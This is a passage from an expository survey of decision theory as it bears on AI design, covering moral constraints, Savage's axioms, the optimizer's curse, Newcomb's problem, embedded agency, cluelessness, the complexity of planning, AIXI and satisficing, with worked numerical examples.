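Wang doubts Chang's wider proposal that machines should stop and wait for a person whenever they face a hard choice. A self-driving car may face many such choices on one journey, and handing each to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. Wang also thinks tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona is perfectly acceptable, whereas Chang thinks there is always something wrong with choosing arbitrarily between options on a par.

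Other doubts concern how Chang applies her theory to AI. Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which systems she means, although a language model can already describe a choice as hard and explain what each option has in its favour. Wang also argues that Chang's definition of hard choices is a poor starting point for engineers, because it is framed in terms of reasons and no current AI responds to reasons.

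The objection about time is decisive for a car in traffic, but it is weak against Chang's own example because a hiring committee can take days to decide. When there is no time to ask people, they can still make the hard choice in advance. In the liver study, policy makers chose a rule that an algorithm would then apply to each organ. A machine might instead settle a hard choice by revising its own objectives. Whether any machine could do this as people do is part of the question of what counts as choosing, which is discussed later.

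### A wrong act with the best outcome

Even a complete ranking of outcomes might not settle what to do. Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save all of them. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, traces the case to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A program that only counted deaths would recommend killing the visitor, because one person would die instead of five, but almost everyone considers the killing wrong.

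Many people conclude that morality includes *constraints* on acts. According to Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids people to perform such an act even to prevent two or more others from each performing a comparable one. Constraints vary in strength. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, illustrate an absolute constraint with the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Others hold that a constraint may be broken when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

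Like the surgeon case, another well-known case supports constraints. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. If the wind blew him off, the result would be better than five deaths. Yet pushing him seems wrong, even though the same people would live and die. The wrongness therefore seems to lie in the act.

Muñoz suggests that some reasons come from the situation an agent already faces, such as an earlier promise or someone's existing right. The man on the bridge was in no danger until someone decided to use him.

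Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can reject these intuitions and insist that five deaths are worse than one, but many prefer to accept the intuitions and change how they rank outcomes.

### Writing constraints into the ranking

*Consequentialising* a rival moral theory means changing the ranking of outcomes so that it reproduces that theory's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that, on this approach, an act's outcome includes everything that would be true if someone performed it. The fact that the surgeon killed someone is then part of the outcome, and the ranking can count it as bad.

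For example, suppose each death scores −1 and each killing adds a further −10. Pushing the man off the footbridge scores −11. The table shows the score for refusing to push him, which depends on who set the trolley going and which killings count.

| Who set the trolley going | Every killing counts | Only the agent's killings count | Only killings the agent commits now count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −5 | −5 | −5 |
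| A murderer | −55 | −5 | −5 |
| The agent, earlier, to kill the workers | −55 | −55 | −5 |

If nobody started the trolley, refusing to push the man scores higher than pushing him, as the constraint requires. If a murderer started it and every killing counts, pushing scores higher, because it replaces five murders with one. The consequentialist can avoid this by giving each agent a separate ranking in which only that agent's killings carry the penalty. The encyclopedia supports such rankings with the example of Abe, who has a special responsibility for his own promises and so can reasonably prefer two other people breaking their promises to breaking his own. But an agent who started the trolley would still have to push the man to reduce the number of killings they commit. To avoid that verdict, the ranking must also depend on the time.

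With these numbers, the constraint no longer holds once at least twelve workers are in danger, because refusing then scores −12 or lower. An absolute constraint must rank any killing by the agent as worse than any number of other deaths. This ranking is coherent when every outcome is certain, but under uncertainty it violates the continuity axiom, so a program that averages ordinary numbers can't represent it.

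### Constraints that resist

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that not every moral theory is a form of consequentialism, even if the outcome can include anything about the act. If every theory were, the claim that the best act has the best outcome would be empty, just as Shah's construction made it empty to say that a system maximises some utility function. Brown lets the consequentialist rank possible worlds in any way, but requires a single complete ranking for everyone, and an act is right exactly when it leads to the highest-ranked world available. He proves that a theory fits this description if and only if it meets three conditions.

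| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Which outcomes are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing |
| No moral dilemmas | Every choice includes at least one right option |
| Dominance | If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* is never right in any choice that includes *x* |

A constraint against violating rights is incompatible with agent neutrality. Suppose only Ann violates a right in one world, and only Ben does in another. Ann ought to choose the second world and Ben the first, so no shared ranking of the two worlds can be right for both of them.

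Separate rankings for Ann and Ben would solve this, and Brown considers combining them into a single ranking of pairs of a world and a person. But Ann never has to choose between a world from her own point of view and a world from Ben's. The combined ranking can therefore place Ann's pairs above or below Ben's without changing what anyone should do, so if one such ranking fits the theory, many do. Brown concludes that the constraint is coherent but gives each person something different to maximise.

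That matters more to a philosopher who wants one account of the good for everyone than to a hospital programming a single machine, which needs only some ranking that gives the right verdicts. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* also disputes the philosophical conclusion, arguing that a consequentialism shared by all agents can include constraints if it assesses outcomes from a first-person perspective.

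A theory with absolute constraints can fail the second condition. If it forbids every violation of a right, and someone can't avoid violating at least one, everything that person could do is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has something at the top, so it can't reproduce this verdict. A program that deletes forbidden options before scoring the rest would have no options left, and its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do in that case. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and is glad that consequentialism excludes them.

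His main example against dominance is a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. When the outcomes are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is acceptable and 80 is not. If an outcome worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80. The outcome worth 80 then becomes acceptable even though the one worth 100 is still available, which cannot happen under a fixed ranking.

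Muñoz raises a different problem, which applies even when consequentialising gives the right verdicts. He argues that consequentialism appeals to people because they think of acting as producing outcomes, so only a bad outcome could make an act wrong. But a consequentialist who treats killing as bad in itself, even when it leads to fewer deaths, has admitted that something else about an act matters. Portmore disagrees, arguing that constraints fit better into a consequentialist theory with a separate ranking for each agent than into a theory that treats them as limits on the pursuit of good outcomes.

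The footbridge scores lend some support to Muñoz. The penalty of −10 came from a prior judgement that pushing the man is wrong, and the restrictions on whose killings count, and when, came from further judgements of the same kind. A program could use these scores to avoid forbidden acts, but its designers would have to know which acts to forbid before writing the scores.

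## Predicting what each option would lead to

In the surgeon and footbridge cases, the agent knows exactly what each act will lead to. The clinic's program has to rely on probabilities, such as a 0.6 chance of a clear road, and it needs a source for them.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities of outcomes as given. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) explains that their theory suits a casino, where an event's probability is how often it happens in the long run. A single horse race has no such long-run record.

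In 1954 Leonard Savage dealt with cases like the horse race by deriving the probabilities from an agent's choices. His theory uses a table with an act in each row and a *state* in each column. *Decision Theory* describes states as contingencies beyond the agent's control. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, the acts are living on a boat and staying in one's home town, and the states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it isn't. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as life on a boat with storm damage.

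Choices between acts can reveal the probability a person assigns to an event. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a dispatcher thinks it is that the main road is clear.

1. The observer offers her £50 if the road is clear, or £50 if she draws a ticket numbered 1 to 50 from a set of 100. She bets on the road, so she thinks a clear road is more likely than one of those tickets.
2. The observer adds winning tickets until she is indifferent, which happens at 60.
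3. Her probability for a clear road is therefore 0.6.

Savage's theorem uses events instead of tickets with agreed odds, and one of his axioms ensures that the agent can divide the states into ever finer events. Another requires that the event she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Under a third, the *sure-thing principle*, states in which two acts have the same outcome shouldn't affect her choice between them. This principle replaces independence, and Allais's choices violate it. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, she chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

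A decision-maker can satisfy the axioms with inaccurate probabilities, as long as her bets are consistent with one another. Binmore gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky and bets consistently on probabilities that differ from the wheel's. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that without information any choice of starting probabilities is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

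### When the true outcome is not on the list

Both theories assume that the list of possibilities is complete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed outcomes, and one of Savage's listed states must be the true one. If the clinic's program lists only a clear road and a jammed one, and then a flood washes the road away, the program has given the true state a probability of zero. Learning from new evidence can't correct this, because Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, multiplies the old probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays zero.

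Savage knew about this limit. According to Binmore, he called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a *small world*, meaning one where the agent can work through the implications of everything it might later learn. *Making decisions in large worlds* reports that he drew the distinction with two proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you can cross some bridges only when you come to them.

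A faster computer can treat more of the world as small. Binmore doesn't think this removes the problem, and points out that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light don't simply add up. A designer could add a state called "something else" and give it a probability of 2%, so that unforeseen events don't get a probability of zero. But the program would still need a utility for outcomes that nobody has described.

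Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why the true hypothesis will usually be missing from the program's list. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it is trying to predict, so it is smaller than that world and can't hold an exact model of it. A program that learns by Bayes' rule will still predict almost as well as the best hypothesis it has, but its beliefs may never settle.

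Suppose the clinic's program considers only two hypotheses, that the road is clear on 75% of days or on 25%, when the true figure is 50%. Each clear day triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each jammed day cuts them to a third. Starting from even odds, four more clear days than jammed ones make the program 81 to 1 confident in the first hypothesis. Sooner or later the jammed days will outnumber the clear ones by four, and it will be just as confident in the second. It will keep swinging between the two however much data it collects. Even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, the proofs that it acts well assume that the true environment is among them.

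### The optimizer's curse

A program can have a complete list of options, and estimates that are right on average, and still pick an option that turns out worse than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Write *μᵢ* for the true expected value of option *i* and *Vᵢ* for the program's estimate of it. The estimates are unbiased, so each *Vᵢ* averages out at *μᵢ*. The program picks the option with the highest estimate, *i\**. If *b* is the option that is truly best, then

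$$E[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; E[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The first step holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for *b*, and the last holds because no option is truly better than *b*. So on average, the estimate for the chosen option is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes give a worse option the highest estimate.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose every option is truly worth 0 and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all *n* estimates fall below *x* is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The average of the highest estimate follows from this.

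| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

All of this apparent value is error, but the effect shrinks when the options really differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the program picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its pick by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.07.

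A wider search can still be worthwhile because it finds better options, even though the program overestimates their value by more. Suppose the true values also vary normally, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 options is then truly worth 1.09 more than the average option, and the best-looking of 1,000 is worth 2.29 more. The program estimates these advantages at 2.18 and 4.58, twice their true size.

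*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the decision may be perfectly good even though the forecast of how well it will turn out is wrong. The forecast matters when someone uses it for a further decision, such as whether to buy a van at all. It also matters when some estimates are more reliable than others, because the least reliable ones are the most likely to rank first by luck.

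Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a *prior*, which describes what the program believed about such options before the analysis. If the true values are normally distributed around *m* with standard deviation *τ*, and an estimate *V* has an error with standard deviation *σ*, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{v} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

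The formula moves each estimate towards the average, and by more when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the van's routes average 40 deliveries, and the program compares a new route with a familiar one.

| Route | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Corrected, if *τ* = 5 | Corrected, if *τ* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 | 10 | 44 | 56 |
| Familiar | 50 | 2.5 | 48 | 49.8 |

If routes rarely differ much, the new route's 60 is probably luck and the familiar route is the better choice, but if routes vary widely, the new one is still ahead. The correction can therefore reverse the choice, and to know whether it should, you need to know how much routes vary and how large the errors are. When these figures are right, the corrected estimate for the winner is right on average, no matter how many options the program compared.

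A clinic that has tried many routes can estimate the spread from its records. A commenter under the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the adjusted figures are just new estimates with the same problem. That objection applies to a kind of plan that nobody has tried, where the prior is a guess, but not to a clinic with good records.

### Two readings of "if I did this"

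Predicting what an option would lead to can mean estimating what happened when people chose it in the past, or what would happen if the program chose it now. Suppose the clinic's old dispatcher used the main road only when the radio reported that it was clear, and it was clear on 90% of the days she used it. If a program uses the road every day, without the radio reports, the road will be clear only 60% of the time. Her choice was associated with a clear road only because she relied on the reports.

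*Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the option. *Causal decision theory* counts only what taking the option would bring about. In the dispatcher's case, an evidential reasoner can reach the right answer by also considering that nobody has listened to the radio. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the two theories disagree even after the agent has used everything it knows.

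An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone.

An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence about the forecast. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. The reasoner therefore takes one box.

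A causal reasoner starts from the fact that the money is either already in the box or not. If *q* is the probability that it is there, the expected payoff is $1,000,000*q* for taking one box and $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 for taking both, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

Evidential and causal theorists also disagree about how to draw Savage's table. If the columns are "the million is there" and "the million isn't there", taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column. Suppose the columns are instead "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while taking both yields $1,000 and $1,001,000. Weighting these columns at 0.99 and 0.01 favors taking one box, which is the evidential answer. A causal theorist will say that the second table breaks Savage's rule that states lie beyond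 the agent's control, since the agent's choice helps determine whether the forecast is right.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Defenders of taking both reply that the predictor has set out to reward people who choose badly, and that a friend who could see into the closed box would always advise taking both. Evidential reasoning favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the disagreement arises even if the predictor is far from perfect.

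The situation is less far-fetched for software than for people, because another program may be able to read its code or may be a copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant mention the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Whatever one copy does, the other does better by defecting. But both copies will make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate. Demski and Garrabrant write that whether an agent can control both copies depends on where it draws the boundary around itself.

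They also describe a card game in which choosing the best act in the moment is not the best policy. Alice draws a high or low card, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she has one. She loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half every time and she loses 25 cents.

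An agent following *updateless decision theory* does whatever it would have committed to before it learned anything, so Alice keeps even a low card hidden. The theory also performs well in Newcomb's problem. Its weakness is that the earlier self has to foresee every situation the agent might face, which is possible only in something like Savage's small world.

### An agent that reasons about its own code

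An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it is about to do. The options it won't take then have a probability of zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined for them because it divides by that zero. Using proofs instead of probabilities leads to a stranger difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the *five-and-ten problem*.

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It has its own source code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets *x*, and if it takes the 10, it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

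Such a proof seems impossible, but consider the sentence *P*: "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of *P*. With enough time, the agent finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The first half of *P* is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
4. The second half is also true. In standard logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
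5. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this, because it has both programs to work from.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.
7. *P* therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

Each step is valid, and *P* is true. But *P* is true only because the agent never takes the 10, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agent did. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thinking doesn't help, and experience never contradicts the proof, because the agent never tries the 10.

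One repair is to have the agent search for any proofs about what it would get for taking each bill, starting with the shortest. In this simple world, the agent then takes the 10 because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short. If someone rewrites the world's code so that the world behaves the same way but is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer, and the agent may find a spurious one first.

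Another suggestion is that a real agent can never be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero but can give absurd answers. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then associates going right with being broken, so it goes left even when the right-hand path is better. The original problem can also return, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof about the case where it does.

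The most promising repair that Demski and Garrabrant discuss is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. It will sometimes take the 10 and learn that doing so yields 10. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to keep it from telling is to have it switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

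This can still mislead an agent that others can predict. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or regards it as a one-off. An agent that concluded that stealing was worthwhile and stole regularly would never get the job, because the interviewer could foresee the thefts.

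Nobody has a general account of how an agent inside the world should work out what its other options would lead to. People still take the $10 without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect advanced machines to take the wrong bill. The clinic's program avoids the question because its designers left the program out of its own model. It treats the choice of route as an input it can set freely, and predicts only traffic and deliveries. That works until something in the world, such as a rival's program or a second copy of itself, responds to a prediction of what it will choose.

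### Effects that nobody can foresee

The clinic's program stops predicting at the end of the day, but the effects of its choices continue. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and, before long, which children are conceived. Everything those children do, and all that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping her.

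The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that such effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total is typically about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better over all of history.

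This need not be a problem for a program that maximises expected utility. For every scenario in which helping her leads to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If the program gives both scenarios the same probability, they cancel out in the average, leaving only the foreseeable effects.

According to Greaves, James Lenman objects that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives a probability of one half that the book is red, but if they are ten colours, it gives one tenth. Greaves answers that this contradiction refutes only an unrestricted version of the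 principle. Medical statistics depends on similar reasoning, and in the old lady's case each story has an exact counterpart.

Greaves thinks a different kind of case is much harder. Charity evaluators recommend paying for bednets because bednets prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the future population, and these later effects may be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that the later effects are good and that they are bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to give the two sides equal weight. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*.

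One way to represent it is to give the agent several probability functions instead of one, much as Wang's ensemble used several scoring functions. Suppose the direct benefit of the nets is worth 10, and the later effects are worth +30 with probability *q* and −30 otherwise. The expected value is then 60*q* − 20. If the evidence allows any *q* from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value ranges from −2 to 22, so buying the nets scores higher than doing nothing on some functions and lower on others. Greaves considers several rules for choosing in this case. A liberal rule permits any act unless some alternative scores higher on every function, so it allows both options here. A restrictive rule forbids an act if an alternative scores higher on even one function, so it allows neither.

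A sceptic would tell the agent to settle on a single *q* and act on it. Greaves grants that this may be correct, but it doesn't explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, by contrast, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Better prediction would help with some of this. In the bednet example, showing that *q* is above one third would be enough, since every remaining function would then favour the nets. Better data on how many children families have when fewer children die could narrow the range. Chaotic effects such as the weather are harder to predict. If small errors double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise. A forecast can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who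 must draw the route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. No amount of computing power would make that map accurate. Part of the disagreement about the nets is over whether a larger population would be good, which is a question about how to score the outcome.

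## Finding the best option with limited computation

A program with the right scores and probabilities still has to find the plan that scores highest. The clinic's program compared only three plans, but a working day is a series of choices. Ten options at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked 10¹² of them a second would take about three years. With 30 steps it would take ten billion times as long, more than twice the age of the universe.

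Faster machines make little difference to this kind of search, because ten times the speed adds only one more step. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, then round down. At that rate, exhaustive search gets one step deeper each year.

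### Planning with full and partial information

A program can solve many problems without checking whole plans by using *dynamic programming*. Suppose that at each step the van is in one of 1,000 situations, each a combination of its position and the traffic. The program starts at the last step and finds the best option in each situation. It then moves back one step and scores each option by its immediate result plus the average value of the situations it could lead to, which it has already worked out. Over 20 steps, it scores 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 options instead of 10²⁰ plans.

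The method works because the program can observe the current situation, so it doesn't matter how the van got there. If the program has only radio reports that may be wrong, every past report could affect the next choice. With two possible reports at each step, there are about a million series of reports after 20 steps, and a complete policy has to specify a choice for each one.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) classified such problems by how quickly the computation needed to solve them grows with their size. Computer scientists use *polynomial* time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, as a rough limit on what is practical. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) studied tasks with no fixed end.

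| What the agent observes | Classification | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| The whole situation | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough, but spreading the work over many processors probably won't speed it up much |
| Nothing | NP-complete | Nobody has a polynomial-time method that works in every case |
| Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | Probably harder still, even with unlimited time to prepare beforehand |
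| Part of the situation, with no fixed end to the task | Undecidable | No program can tell in every case whether a good enough plan exists |

An agent that observes nothing usually does worse than one that observes part of the situation, but its planning is easier because it needs only one list of actions, not a response to every possible series of observations.

The limit in the last row is less severe for an agent that discounts the future. Madani and colleagues' result also covers finding a nearly best plan, but only when the agent doesn't discount. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, rewards after step 50 add at most about 0.05 to a total that could reach 10, so a planner can ignore them and lose very little.

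The first row also needs a caveat because it measures a problem's size by its number of situations. A town with 50 roads, each clear or jammed, takes a few lines to describe but has about 10¹⁵ situations. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that for some very compact descriptions, no method can compute the best policy in polynomial time.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

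These results describe the hardest cases of each kind of problem, and real problems, such as planning a route through a town, are not designed to be hard. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires. They also say that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from more efficient search. For example, a program can learn to estimate how promising a position is without playing the game out.

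If a rule of thumb narrows 10 options to 3 at each step, the time to search 20 steps on the same computer falls from three years to less than a hundredth of a second, and searching 30 steps takes under four minutes. But the rule may discard an option that is part of the best plan. If it has a 99% chance of keeping the right option at each step, independent of the other steps, the search will still include the best 20-step plan about 82% of the time.

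Some worst-case limits also rest on conjectures. 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The *exponential time hypothesis* holds that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that one of their models had disproved the hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's algorithm needs less than exponential time but still more than polynomial time. A proof-checking program confirmed a slightly weaker bound that would still refute the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports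 that no independent expert had yet validated the proof. If the proof holds up, some hard problems are easier than most researchers assumed. The undecidability results don't depend on this conjecture.

### An agent with unlimited computation

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) observes that unlimited computation would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because the driving problem is hard even to define well. Hutter tries to define such problems in general with a theoretical agent called AIXI.

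AIXI acts in cycles until the end of a fixed lifetime *m*. In each cycle it takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

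Here *k* is the current cycle, *U* is a universal computer (one that can run any program), *q* is a program that might describe the environment, and *ℓ(q)* is the length of *q* in bits.

1. AIXI keeps every program that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took.
2. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one.
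3. It looks ahead to the end of its lifetime, averaging over what the programs predict and assuming that it will take the best action at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest average total reward, observes the result and starts again.

This is expected utility maximisation with total reward as the utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with a utility function over whole histories. A best policy then exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility.

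No computer can run AIXI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives two reasons: there are infinitely many possible environments, and some programs run for ever without producing an answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe a subtler obstacle, which is that when the calculated values of two actions keep matching to more and more decimal places, a finite calculation may never reveal whether they are exactly equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approximate such an agent by improving its answer for as long as it runs, but nobody can tell when the answer has become good enough.

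Hutter also designed a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each a limited time *t*. Its computation time is on the order of *t* × 2ˡ. If the limit is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters of text, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰. At 10¹² operations a second, running that many programs would take 40 billion years even if each needed only one operation. But a much looser approximation learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules at the start.

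### When the best agent has a bad prior

Even if AIXI could run, it might act badly. Its starting probabilities, or prior, depend on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short in one computer's language may be long in another's. This matters little for prediction, because switching languages changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

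One of their examples is the *dogmatic prior*, which can be built around any policy that a computer can follow, such as keeping the van on the main road. Most of the prior's weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Suppose that environment has a weight of 99%, rewards run from 0 to 1, and staying on the main road is worth 0.3. Leaving it is worth at most 0.01, so the agent stays. While it stays, the other environments predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can reduce the 99%. Like the agent that never tried the $10 bill, it never gets the evidence that would correct its beliefs. With a prior of this kind, AIXI could correctly predict only a third of the digits in a sequence of 0s and 1s, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

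Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival, so no rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops the time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

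Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the priors in their examples are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. A more practical answer is to make the agent explore, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says can alleviate the problem. But exploration can be harmful. One agent that is sure to approach the best possible average performance in the long run has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

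### No free lunch

The choice of a search method also depends on assumptions about the world. According to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, all search methods that satisfy certain conditions perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, suppose that each of three plans scores either 0 or 1, and all eight ways of assigning the scores are equally likely. A method that checks two different plans finds a 1 in six of the eight cases, whichever two it checks. Seeing the first score doesn't help it choose the second plan, because the scores are unrelated.

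Giving every possible problem the same weight is a very strong assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that it makes experience useless for prediction. After 1,000 years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. It also means nearly all the problems in the average have no pattern to exploit. Among long strings of 0s and 1s, at most about one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

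*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much of their structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. If so, one method can be better than another on nearly everything people care about. The No Free Lunch theorem rules out only a method that is better on average over every conceivable problem, so a capable system's advantage comes from assumptions that happen to fit the problems it faces.

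### When to stop searching

Simon proposed *satisficing* as an alternative to the full calculation. The chooser sets an *aspiration level* in advance and takes the first option that reaches it. The right level depends on how much time and computation further searching would take.

Suppose the clinic's program works out routes one at a time, and each route is equally likely to be worth anything from 30 to 60 deliveries. Working out a route delays the van and costs 0.6 deliveries. If the best route so far is worth *b*, a new one beats it with probability (60 − *b*)/30, and by (60 − *b*)/2 on average when it does. The average gain from examining one more route is therefore

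$$\frac{(60-b)^2}{60}.$$

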